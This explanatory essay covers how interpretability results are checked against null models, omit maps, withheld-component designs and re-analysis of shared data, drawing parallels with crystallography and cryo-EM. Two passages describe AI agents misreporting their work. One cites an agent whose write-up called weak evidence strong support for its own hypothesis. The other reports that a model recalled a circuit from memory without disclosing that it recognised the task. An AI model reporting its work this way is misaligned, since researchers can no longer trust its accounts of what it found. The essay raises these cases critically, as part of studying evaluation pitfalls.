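Feature descriptions also scored almost as well when the directions stayed near their random values (0.88) as they did after full training (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random versions match the trained ones, so these tests can't show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

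The probing results are the best support for this. An autoencoder with random directions keeps nearly nine-tenths of the trained one's advantage over guessing, which would score 0.50. Among 73,728 features, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

The editing results are less convincing. The score averages how well an edit changes one fact and how well it leaves others unchanged, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. By this measure, random directions achieved very little and full training achieved a good deal more. In a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one, so the test could not distinguish them.

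The version with nearly random directions did best, but its directions are less random than that description suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to the starting one. Two random directions in this model would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore move every feature a long way towards something meaningful. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of 0.31 to a direction at right angles, the editing score fell only to 0.68. That result is more impressive, but it still doesn't test random directions.

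The paper's own significance tests also favour training. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version was run only three times, so the lack of a significant difference in the remaining comparisons is weak evidence that the two versions are equal.

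Korznikov and colleagues also ran the opposite kind of control, using artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Although the artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network, the experiment shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

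### Ranking the real network among random ones

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many places without correcting for the number that would pass by chance.

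Such a correction would not have helped Heap and colleagues, because the features in their random networks really did fit their descriptions. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose comparing the real network with random ones. The researcher runs the whole method on the real network and on B randomized copies, and gives each result a score, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

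If the real network were no different from the B random ones, it would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 networks, so its chance of coming first would be 1/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100, it is 0.0099.

Twenty random networks are enough only for a single test. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of GPT-2 small and divides the threshold by 12 needs at least 239, and one who tests all 144 attention heads needs 2,879. Training that many probes takes little compute, but training that many sparse autoencoders takes a lot. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor to train each autoencoder, so even 20 random networks would take about 240 hours for one layer.

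Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the first, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative from BERT's activations, averaged over the text. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer of the random networks. The activations of a network with random weights still contain information about which words are in a review, and words such as "terrible" probably help the probe a lot.

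In the second task, the probe identified parts of speech. All layers beat the strategy of always choosing the most common answer, but only the middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already available in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. Only the margin over the random networks therefore shows what BERT has learned to compute.

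The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the later layers were random. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and after passing through all the random layers they still explained about 38%. The trained layers improved on this only slightly, yet by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, because the random networks varied so little. Most of the information about location was already in the embeddings, but a reader who saw only the significance test might think that the model's layers build a detailed map of the world.

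### Six circuits on trial

For circuits, the comparison can be made within the trained network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). Two came from small networks into which researchers had programmed a known algorithm, so the correct circuit was known. The other four were the name-completion circuit, an induction circuit, a circuit that completes a year so that it is later than a given one, and a "docstring" circuit that completes the documentation of a Python function.

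An ideal circuit would have to pass three tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half the inputs.
- Independence: once the researchers knock the circuit out, the score of what remains should have no statistical relationship with the full model's score.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that serves no purpose.

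To test minimality, Shi and colleagues needed connections that serve no purpose. They added random paths to the circuit, removed one of the new connections, and recorded how much the score changed. Repeating this many times shows how large a change to expect from removing a useless connection. A connection in the original circuit is redundant if removing it changes the score by no more than that.

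| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programmed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The programmed circuits are a positive control, since they show that a circuit can pass. The name-completion circuit's failure on independence fits Wang and colleagues' finding that other heads took over from the name movers, although their circuit already includes eight backup heads. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect on how well each circuit reproduced the model.

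These tests reverse the burden of proof used in the randomized-network test. Shi and colleagues assume that a circuit is ideal and look for evidence against it, so a circuit is more likely to pass if they use fewer inputs. They regard a pass as strong evidence, but it is strong only if the test had enough data to detect a flaw. With a lot of data, even a trivial flaw can make a circuit fail the independence test.

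The equivalence test also ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores slightly lower than the model on every input fails, while one that scores far higher on half the inputs and far lower on the rest passes. As with the adding network on which causal scrubbing gave a misleading result, researchers also need to look at the errors on individual inputs.

Shi and colleagues therefore add more flexible tests that compare a circuit with random circuits from the same network. In one, they check whether the proposed circuit reproduces the model better than a chosen share of the random ones, such as 90%. How hard this test is to pass depends on how the researcher draws the random circuits. Shi and colleagues conclude that the four circuits from language models are far from random, though none is ideal. Li and Subramani's comparison with circuits for other tasks is harder to pass.

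### Choosing what to randomize

Each kind of null model removes something different, so researchers have to choose one that fits their claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the choice, since it affects what a positive result means.

| Null model | What stays the same | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and inputs | Could the result come from these alone? |
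| Random layers, trained embeddings | Architecture, inputs and token vectors | Did the layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block reset | The rest of the trained network | Does the result depend on what this block learned? |
| Rotated activations | Distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| Shuffled labels | The network and its activations | Could the method fit labels unrelated to the inputs? |
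| Partly trained checkpoint | Architecture, inputs and part of the training | Did the result appear when the network learned the behaviour? |

The wrong null can lead researchers to reject a good result or accept a bad one. For example, rotating the activations should hardly change a linear probe's accuracy, because the probe can adapt to the rotation. This would be no reason to doubt the probe. But if someone claimed that particular neurons stood for particular concepts, an equally good result after rotation would seriously undermine that claim. Bolukbasi and colleagues found something similar in BERT, where annotators saw patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons.

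Shuffled labels have the opposite weakness. The film-review probe would easily beat a probe trained on shuffled labels because reviews contain information about whether they are positive, but that comparison would not show that a random network provides much the same information. A control task is stricter than shuffling because each word keeps its made-up label throughout, so a probe can do well on new sentences by memorizing words.

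Resetting one block may also disrupt later layers in ways unrelated to the proposed mechanism, because they were trained on that block's normal output and now receive random output. If the result disappears, the block may have been part of the mechanism, or the reset may only have damaged the network. Redwood Research preferred real activations to zeros in causal scrubbing for much the same reason.

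### Is a random network too easy to beat?

Méloux and colleagues themselves describe correcting these false positives as a low bar. GPT-2 is already known to be a trained network, so showing that it differs from a random one reveals little new. Nearly any measurement that responds to training will show a difference, even one that a researcher has misinterpreted. A false account of how GPT-2 completes names could still score far above both chance and anything found in a random network, because it might overlap with the true mechanism or pick up something correlated with it.

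The test also does not resolve non-identifiability. If two incompatible circuits both reproduce a trained network perfectly, both will beat the random networks by the same margin. A small p-value shows that training affected the score, but the researcher still has to show that the proposed mechanism is the reason.

This test sets a low bar, but it is worth running because popular methods fail it. The film-review probe failed at every layer, and the average description score for autoencoder features barely distinguished trained networks from random ones. The flexible alignment maps that Sutter and colleagues trained also fitted random networks perfectly. The test is most useful for checking a method before anyone relies on it, and less useful for deciding whether a particular explanation is true.

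A harder null would be closer to noise substitution, which removes only the fine detail of the images and keeps the coarse detail. For the name-completion circuit, one candidate is a network that has learned a lot of English but can't yet do the task, as was true of Sutter and colleagues' Pythia model just before training step 3,000. A researcher could run the circuit search on the last checkpoint that fails the task and check whether the method still reports name movers and S-inhibition heads. If it does, the method may be finding them because the researcher described them in advance. The heads may also have formed before the network could use them, and the researcher would have to ablate them in later checkpoints to find out.

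## Leaving the expected part out of the hypothesis

Researchers can also check, without changing the network, whether a method finds only what they described in advance. They remove one part of the hypothesis, repeat the analysis, and see whether the result still includes that part. Crystallographers have used the same approach since at least 1984 with omit maps, and cryo-EM researchers have recently adapted it to templates.

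### Deleting atoms and looking for them again

To make an omit map, a crystallographer deletes the doubtful atoms from the model, calculates phases from the remaining atoms, and makes a new density map. Real atoms should reappear in the new map, though weakly, and atoms that existed only in the model should not. Crystallographers mostly use the method for ligands (small molecules bound to a protein), water molecules and poorly resolved side chains.

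The way crystallographers delete the atoms can itself create the density they expect to see. Refinement programs fill the space outside the model with a uniform density that represents disordered water. Some crystallographers keep the doubtful atoms in the file but set their occupancy, the share of molecules in the crystal that contain them, to zero. The atoms then scatter no X-rays, but the program still keeps the water density out of their space. In *Polder maps*, Liebschner, Afonine and colleagues (2017) placed a ligand at an arbitrary spot in the water of a crystal and set its occupancy to zero. The map showed strong density in the shape of the ligand, although the spot contained only water.

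Deleting the atoms has the opposite drawback, because the program fills the gap with water, which can hide a weakly bound ligand. A polder map keeps both atoms and water out of a larger region, so the hole no longer has the ligand's shape. Liebschner and colleagues also calculated the maps expected with and without the ligand. For the invented ligand, the real map had a correlation of 0.28 with the map that included the ligand and 0.51 with the map that left it out. For a genuine ligand in the same crystal, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.65.

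### Traces of the deleted atoms

Even a complete deletion may not remove a part's influence on the map if refinement has already shifted the neighbouring atoms to compensate. In *Iterative-build OMIT maps*, Terwilliger, Grosse-Kunstleve and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this on a published structure in which part of the chain was probably out of step with the sequence by one amino acid. The map showed a lysine side chain where a later, sharper structure has only an oxygen atom pointing that way. The false side chain was still visible after they deleted that stretch and refined the rest.

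Simulated annealing can remove more of these traces. The program simulated heating the model to 5,000 K and then cooling it, so that atoms could escape the positions they had settled into. This greatly reduced the false density but also weakened the density of the whole stretch. Terwilliger and colleagues got the best result by rebuilding the surrounding chain three times while keeping the doubtful stretch out of every density calculation.

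The improvement hardly shows in their summary numbers, so seeing it required looking at the lysine. The map's correlation with the wrong model fell only from 0.68 to 0.65, but the wrong model and the better structure are so similar that even a map calculated from the better structure would have a correlation of 0.66 with the wrong model.

A composite omit map extends the test to the whole structure. The crystallographer divides the crystal's repeating unit into regions, omits each one in turn, and combines the maps of the omitted regions into one. Terwilliger and colleagues used 128 regions for the protein antitrypsin, starting from the structure of a related protein. At first, a simple omit map of one region was very hard to interpret because the model around it was poor, with an R-free of 0.48. After ten cycles of rebuilding the model outside the omitted region, R-free averaged 0.34 across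 the regions, and a helix was clearly visible in the omitted region. The helix was about 2 Å from where the starting model had placed it, so the starting model can't have produced it.

Crystallographers still combine the two techniques. *Crystallographic data for Pyrococcus furiosus dolichylphosphate mannose synthase* describes composite omit maps with simulated annealing and says that the annealing effectively removes model bias. Terwilliger and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody can be certain that annealing has removed all of it. Never putting the part in the model is safer. The problem may be uncommon in finished work. In *SA omit map*, a 2009 mailing-list post, Terwilliger said he had struggled to find significant bias in recent structures and needed Kleywegt's help to find the lysine example.

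Omit maps may not settle a dispute when the density for the omitted atom is weak. Photosystem II, the enzyme that splits water in photosynthesis, may take up an extra oxygen atom after two flashes of light. Wang concluded from omit maps in 2024 that it does not. Li, Suga and Shen (2026), in *Comment on Photosystem II*, used the same data and concluded that it does. Wang had sharpened the map, and they say sharpening can merge two atoms only 2 Å apart. They instead made separate omit maps for two forms of the enzyme that were mixed in the crystal, and the extra density appeared only in the form that should contain the atom. Both sides had left the atom out but disagreed about how to process and interpret the resulting density.

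### Baited reconstruction

In cryo-EM, researchers omit the part they expect to find from the template. Lucas, Himes and colleagues (2021), in *Locating macromolecular assemblies in cells by 2D template matching with cisTEM*, searched images of bacteria using only the large half of a ribosome as the template. The small half appeared in the average of the matches, although only its coarse shape was reliable. Lucas, Himes and Grigorieff (2023), in *Baited reconstruction with 2D template matching for high-resolution structure determination*, then tested whether fine detail would also appear. The template serves as bait, and researchers look for structure in the real molecule that the template lacks.

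They first used images of beta-galactosidase with a ligand bound to it. They made the template from an X-ray structure without the ligand and cut out everything within 10 Å of a point in each binding pocket. A search of 558 micrographs found 59,259 matches above a score of 7.3, the threshold at which they expected one false match per micrograph. They raised the threshold to 9.0 and averaged the remaining 55,627 particles. The average showed the ligand, the parts of the pocket they had cut from the template, and individual water molecules. It was almost identical to a map other researchers had made from the same images by conventional methods.

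A control search of about half the micrographs for GroEL, a protein of similar size that should not have been there, found 53 matches above the lower threshold and none above 9.0. The stricter selection therefore seems to have contained very little noise.

The second test used ribosomes inside slices of yeast cells, where other molecules clutter the background. The researchers removed every 20th residue from the template, about 3% of its mass. They lost only 120 of roughly 12,200 detections, less than 1%, and the missing amino acids and nucleotides reappeared in the average. Scattering the gaps let them check for bias throughout the ribosome without making the template much worse at finding it.

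They also defined a measure of template bias:

Ω = (ρ_full − ρ_omit) / ρ_full

Here ρ_full is the density in the omitted regions when the search uses the full template, and ρ_omit is the density in the same regions when it uses the template with gaps. Ω is 0 if the omitted residues return at full strength and 1 if they appear only when the template contains them.

If aligned noise reproduces the template as strongly as a real particle does, Ω equals the fraction of selected particles that are false matches. Suppose a fraction f of them are noise. With the full template, all the particles contribute to the density at a given residue, which we can scale to 1. With that residue omitted from the template, only the real particles contribute there, so the density is 1 − f and Ω equals f.

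Lucas and colleagues predicted the false-positive rate from a formula for Gaussian noise, but Ω did not follow it. The background in a cell is uneven, so more noise passed at low thresholds than the formula predicted. They then estimated that the images contained 13,456 real targets and counted all detections beyond that number as false. Ω was roughly proportional to the false-positive rate from this recount, which is also approximate. At strict thresholds, Ω levelled off at about 8% instead of falling to zero, probably because the program aligned even real particles slightly in the template's favour.

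### Half the density from the template

Small proteins are a harder test because they give the program less signal to align. In *Improved cryo-EM reconstruction of sub-50 kDa complexes using 2D template matching*, Zhang, Grant and Grigorieff (2026) applied the method to a part of protein kinase A with a mass of about 43 kilodaltons (kDa), compared with 465 for beta-galactosidase. An earlier analysis of 74,413 particles from the same images had not resolved the pocket that holds ATP, which supplies the kinase with phosphate.

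Zhang and colleagues removed the ATP, two metal ions and six amino acids from the template, and kept only 7,353 particles. All the removed parts reappeared in the map, but not at full strength. The fitted occupancy was 0.61 for the ATP and averaged 0.72 for the six amino acids, compared with 0.96 for a group of amino acids that had stayed in the template.

Ω was between 46% and 53% in the versions tested, so the template supplied about half of the density in the test regions when it included them, through either noise particles or poor alignment of real ones. Researchers can reasonably conclude that the ATP is there, but they have reason to be wary of fine detail that the template already contained. When Zhang and colleagues used a structure predicted by AlphaFold 3 as the template, the map copied some of its side chains.

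To check the rest of the protein, they made a composite map from 36 templates, each lacking about ten amino acids. Density returned across the protein, but it was weak or broken in some places. The amount they could remove was also limited. When they left out the ATP and everything within 5.5 Å of it, the ATP still came back, but many of the surrounding amino acids did not return clearly.

They compared selection thresholds partly by how well the omitted parts reappeared. Choosing a threshold this way could make the recovery look somewhat better than it would on fresh data, but it is unlikely to create density shaped like ATP.

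### Circuit searches without a hypothesis

The equivalent for a circuit would be to leave one component out of the hypothesis while keeping the network intact. Ablating the component would instead change the network itself, like washing the ligand out of the crystal. One search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that left a predicted component out of the hypothesis, although older work or work under another name may exist.

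The closest studies give a search method no hypothesis and check how much of a known circuit it recovers. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports that six algorithms applied to the name-completion task in GPT-2 small found between none and two-thirds of the published heads. The algorithm that found none scored perfectly when everything outside its circuit was set to zero, while the one that found the most scored only 0.217. *S³martCirc* (2026) also treats recovery of the published circuit as a sign of success. *MechRL* (2026) holds out entire behaviours to test whether a search procedure learned on some tasks works on others.

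These studies show whether a method reaches an accepted answer, but they can't show how much a researcher's hypothesis would have changed the result. An analyst can also form a hypothesis and favour it during a search that starts without one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes AI agents that had to find known circuits using their own hypotheses. In one name-completion run, the agent's circuit did worse than a random one, but the write-up described the evidence as strongly supporting the agent's hypothesis.

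Removing a component from a circuit and checking whether the faithfulness score falls may not be enough to test whether the component belongs there. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test, swapping parts of published circuits for other parts of the network while keeping each circuit the same size. They judged the circuits by their answers on new prompts, replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. For the circuit that completes a year, a faithfulness score based on zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 55.6% of comparisons between the original and an altered version.

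When both measurements used activations from other prompts, this happened in only 1.7% of comparisons. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the type of ablation, and neither type is obviously right. But restoring a missing component may add little to the score under zero ablation, so a search that maximizes that score may not restore it.

### A withheld-component test

A proposed design could test, for example, whether researchers would still find the four S-inhibition heads in the name-completion circuit if nobody had told them to expect such heads. The researchers would write two versions of the hypothesis, a full one and one that omits these heads and anything added to the account because of them. Separate analysts would work from each version, with the same tools and the same amount of computing time, and return a fixed-length list of heads.

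The shorter hypothesis must not reveal what was left out. If it includes heads that detect the repeated name, heads that copy the remaining name, and an unknown step connecting the two, most analysts will guess the step. This would repeat the mistake of keeping water out of a ligand-shaped hole. The organizer could withhold a different class of heads in each run, as in a composite omit map, and withhold nothing in some runs.

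Both groups would also avoid reusing prompts, cutoffs and metrics chosen with the full hypothesis in mind. These could still favour the missing heads, much as the shifted positions of neighbouring atoms preserve traces of deleted ones. Someone who doesn't know which heads are missing should therefore write the prompts from a plain description of the task.

If r_full and r_omit are the shares of the withheld heads that the two groups find, a bias score for circuits would be

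Ω_c = (r_full − r_omit) / r_full

Suppose ten analysts in each group look for the four heads. Those with the full hypothesis report them 36 times out of 40 (0.90), and the others 24 times (0.60), so Ω_c is 0.33. However, a random list of 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would include 18% of the withheld heads on average. Subtracting this from both shares raises Ω_c to about 0.42.

Researchers would also have to report r_omit, because an algorithm that never uses the hypothesis has an Ω_c of 0 even if it finds almost nothing. They should also add a false component, such as four randomly chosen heads, to some copies of the full hypothesis. If analysts report the false component when the hypothesis includes it and rarely otherwise, the method is returning what it was given, as with the invented ligand.

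The name-completion circuit is useful for explaining the design but is a poor test for AI agents. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 could list the circuit's heads and their functions from memory, including all four S-inhibition heads. The model did not mention recognizing the task while analysing it. When the researchers mixed random results into its experimental results, its accuracy fell substantially only once more than 70% of the mixture was random. It may have been relying on memory, or it may still have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise. Testing an agent would require a circuit that isn't in its training data.

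### Backup heads and correlated features

Redundancy could make a real component look like a product of the hypothesis. Suppose two heads back each other up, as some do in GPT-2 small. An analyst who ablates heads one at a time will miss both, while an analyst with the full hypothesis would know to ablate them together. Ω_c would then be high even though both heads are real.

An analyst might also return a backup head instead of the withheld one, which would be scored as a failure. The organizer should therefore withhold interchangeable heads as a group and count finding any of them as a recovery. Lucas and colleagues similarly removed every symmetry-related copy of the beta-galactosidase pocket, because a remaining copy could have revealed the missing part.

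Researchers can look for interchangeable heads by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions change. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, swapping two name movers changed the predictions less than swapping a name mover with heads of other classes. The organizer would have to run these swaps before the test and keep the results from the analysts.

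Correlation is a bigger problem for features. A researcher might fit the activations using the features already in the hypothesis, then look for the withheld feature in what remains. If the strengths of a known feature and the withheld feature have correlation c across the prompts, a linear fit to the known feature also removes a share c² of the withheld feature's variation. With a correlation of 0.9, only 19% remains because the fit attributes the rest to the known feature, just as refined atoms compensate for a neighbour that should not be in the model.

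Correlation can also produce a false success. In the name-completion sentences, the repeated name always belongs to the person who gives the object, so a head that tracks the giver could be mistaken for one that tracks repetition. Prompts in which a stranger hands over the drink would help separate the two. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also describes it as an open question whether circuits made of features have as many alternatives as circuits made of components.

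A high Ω_c would therefore not be enough to reject a component. The kinase's amino acids were real even though Ω was about 50%. Before dropping the S-inhibition heads, researchers would need to repeat the search, ablating several heads at once and using prompts that break the correlations.

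## Repeating other people's analyses from shared data

People who didn't propose the circuit can repeat the search, and they may be less attached to the original answer. In crystallography, the Protein Data Bank stores diffraction data alongside the atomic models, so anyone can compare a model with the measurements it was based on. Crystallographers have used this data to re-analyse thousands of each other's structures.

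### What the archives require

The Protein Data Bank did not always require the data behind a structure, but it had made them mandatory by the time *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011) set out the conclusions of a task force on checking X-ray structures. The task force recommended that the archive give each depositor a short validation report, and that journals consider making authors share it with referees. The report would show each measure of quality as a percentile, both among all structures and among those at a similar resolution, so a biologist who doesn't know what a good R-free looks like could still see that a structure is worse than most. One drawback is that an old structure's percentile falls as newer structures get better, even though the old structure has not changed.

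The report would also flag problems in individual parts of a structure. In one example from Read and colleagues, a crystallographer had built a threonine side chain backwards, which put some atoms several ångströms out of place and two bond angles 5 and 7 standard deviations from their normal values. A mistake of that size would hardly affect R-free. They say the recommended checks would also have flagged several high-profile structures that were wrong or probably fabricated.

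The public cryo-EM archive now requires researchers to deposit both half-maps with a single-particle structure, so anyone can recalculate the Fourier shell correlation. But the half-maps already contain any template bias they share. Someone checking for that bias needs the particle images, which Heymann used to test the disputed HIV map, and ideally the micrographs from which the program picked them.

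### Refining thousands of structures again

According to *PDB_REDO*, crystallographers often lose interest in a structure once they have deposited it, so Robbie Joosten and others wrote a program to refine old structures automatically. *Re-refinement from deposited X-ray data can deliver improved models* (Joosten, Womack and colleagues, 2009) reports that the program lowered R-free for 78% of 1,195 structures with a resolution of 2.00 Å.

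The next step was to run the program on every suitable structure at 2.7 Å or better, which would have taken a single processor about 17 years. The program refined 15,034 of 16,807 structures, and 10,046 of those (67%) had a lower R-free than the archive listed. Much of the gain came from describing atomic motion better, by treating groups of atoms as rigid bodies that shift and rock together. Without this change, R-free fell for only 53% of structures, and usually by very little. Refinement typically moved the atoms by only tenths of an ångström.

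Two biases affect the 67%, in opposite directions. The program chose the version of each structure with the lowest R-free from up to seven candidates, so the test spots had some influence on the result. However, the program usually calculated a slightly higher R-free than the archive listed before it changed anything, which made improvements harder to show. On checks that don't use R-free, the new models had more normal backbone angles and fewer overlapping atoms, but their side-chain and packing scores did not improve significantly.

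After the automatic step, Joosten and colleagues also hand-corrected five structures that they needed for other projects. The table shows how many percentage points R-free fell from its original value.

| Archive code | After automatic refinement | After corrections by hand |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1LF2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| 1ZCS | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 2ETE | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 2QC1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 2VNO | 0 | 0.6 |

In two of the five, nearly all the improvement came from manual work. For 1LF2, this included deleting 84 doubtful water molecules and replacing a lysine with an arginine that fitted the density better.

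The figures for 2ETE are less reliable than the others. When Joosten and colleagues recalculated R and R-free from the deposited files, the two differed by only 0.1 points, which suggests that the file marked the wrong spots as the test set. The larger project left out 4,082 structures, nearly a fifth of those available, because their files did not show which spots belonged to the test set. The archive held their measurements, but without that label nobody could use R-free to compare the old and new models fairly.

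### Mistakes that automatic refinement leaves in place

The program is designed to leave ligands and amino acid types as the depositor modelled them, so a ligand that isn't there will stay in the model until someone looks at the map. In 2QC1, Joosten and colleagues removed ten surplus oxygen atoms from a chain of sugars attached to the protein. Sugars lose an oxygen atom when they link together, but the original model still contained these atoms. The map showed strong negative density at each one, meaning the model had more electrons there than the data supported.

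*Avoidable errors in deposited macromolecular structures* (Dauter, Wlodawer and colleagues, 2014) describes a case in which expectation probably played a part. The structure 4MLU shows an inhibitor bound to a protein called Plk1. At one end of the inhibitor, the crystallographers fitted the phosphate-bearing chain they expected, in two alternative positions, into electron density that has room only for water molecules. At the other end, they overlooked clear density for a chemical change to a histidine. The resolution was 1.45 Å, so poor data can't explain either mistake.

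Automatic refinement is also poor at correcting atoms far from their correct positions, because it moves them in small steps and stops at the nearest good fit. In 3I34, a structure of the enzyme proteinase K at 1.0 Å, more than 20 side chains lay outside very clear density. The program corrected some of them only partly, and it left a serine where the map shows an aspartic acid. Dauter and colleagues found the same kind of error in 19 related structures by the same authors, all derived from one older model at 2.4 Å. As with MsbA, early mistakes were carried into later structures, although here the data were good enough to show them immediately.

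A 2012 paper, also titled *PDB_REDO*, describes a later version of the program that tries to rebuild every side chain, including those that no check has flagged. It does not rebuild side chains in the structures with the poorest resolution, because their maps are usually too unclear for unsupervised rebuilding. These are also the structures in which a crystallographer can most easily make a large mistake.

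In *Exploration of questionable backbone conformations in crystallographic structure models*, Sarrau, Baillif and colleagues (2025) point out that neighbouring molecules in a crystal can distort a protein, and that re-refining the model doesn't remove the distortion either. Of the 826 structures they studied, 132 had no re-refined version, most likely because the archive lacked complete data for them.

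### Two explanations of the same small networks

The clearest example of re-analysis in interpretability involves small networks that learn to combine operations from a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the six ways to turn or flip an equilateral triangle so that it looks the same. These are also the six ways to rearrange three objects placed at the triangle's corners. The network receives two operations and must output the single operation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Researchers have mostly studied S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects.

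Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Each operation a has a matrix ρ(a), which for the triangle is a 2 × 2 rotation or reflection. The network multiplies the two input matrices and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹)

where tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal. For the right answer, the matrices multiply to the identity matrix, and the score is 2. The two answers that differ from it by a turn of 120° or 240° score −1, and the three that differ by a flip score 0.

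In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task with the same architecture and proposed that the networks follow individual objects. For example, one neuron might test whether the object at corner 1 ends up at corner 3, with the triangle's corners assigned the numbers 1, 0 and −1. The first operation moves that object to some corner, and the neuron receives the negative of that corner's number. The second operation moves an object from some corner to corner 3, and the neuron receives that corner's number. If the two corners are the same, the numbers cancel and the object ends up at corner 3.

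If the corners differ, the sum is not zero. A positive sum activates the neuron, which lowers the score of every answer that moves an object from corner 1 to corner 3. The network needs other neurons for negative sums. With neurons for all nine pairs of corners, the network can rule out every wrong answer. The operations that move corner 1 to corner 3 form a coset, which we get by following each operation in a subgroup with the same extra operation. Here the subgroup consists of the operations that leave corner 1 in place.

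These explanations are hard to tell apart by looking at the network's output. Suppose a network scores each answer by counting the corners where it matches the right answer. The right answer scores 3, answers that differ by a flip score 1, and answers that differ by a turn score 0. Each score is one more than the matrix score, and adding 1 to every score doesn't change the network's predictions. The same is true of S₅ and its most common matrices, so output scores that fit the matrix explanation also fit the coset explanation.

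Each team looked for and found the structure that its own explanation predicted. Chughtai and colleagues showed that two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in one network's output scores and almost all of the variation in its input weights. Removing the product of the main kind of matrix from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, compared with about 4.79 for random guessing. But that product accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the main group of hidden neurons, and the team did not fully explain how the neurons multiply the matrices.

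Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on rearrangements of six objects. For each neuron, they searched all subgroups for the one whose cosets best explained its inputs. More than 99% of neurons fitted this pattern to some extent, and most barely varied within a coset. In 126 of the S₅ networks, removing the neurons that did not fit did not affect accuracy. The only matrix multiplication they found evidence for was multiplication of single numbers that track whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

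### How a third team connected them

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that explains both sets of results. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who defended DAS.) In the triangle example, an arrow b runs from the centre to each corner, and the matrices map these three arrows onto one another. Each neuron measures how far each arrow extends along one fixed direction a. If a is parallel to a side of the triangle, the three measurements are in proportion to 1, 0 and −1. The numbers in the coset explanation are therefore the positions of the corners along direction a.

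In full, when operation y comes first and x second, the score of answer z is

score(z) = −Σ (b · ρ(z)b′) ReLU(b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′)

The sum covers all pairs of arrows b and b′, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. If the arrows have length 1 and their positions along a are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2, and the others score 0.5 or −1.

Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have this form exactly when they fit both earlier descriptions. The new explanation adds that the neurons work together by sharing one direction and covering every pair of arrows. It also explains why networks trained on S₅ learn one kind of 4 × 4 matrix much more often than another. The first needs 5 arrows and 25 neurons, while the second needs 10 arrows and 100 neurons.

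They then measured how complete the explanations were by calculating how much accuracy each one could guarantee. Their program builds an idealized network that follows an explanation exactly, and calculates the right answer's lead over the others. It also calculates the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also be right. The share of inputs for which this holds is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

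Trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs would give a network's exact accuracy without any explanation, so a lower bound on accuracy derived from an explanation is informative only if it takes less computation. For 100 networks trained on S₅, the bound from the new explanation averaged 50.4% and took about a third of the time needed to try every pair. It was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the rest. The bound from the coset explanation was 0% for every network.

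The 0% is weak evidence against the coset explanation, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and the program used the worst case for everything Stander and colleagues had left unspecified. The failures of the new explanation were more useful. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found 45 in which the neurons did not share one direction or some pairs of arrows were missing. In the other 55, the average bound was 91.7%.

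They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the integers modulo 53 are the whole group and the one containing only zero, so cosets can't explain how the networks work.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' weights | 1% | 3.85% |
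| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
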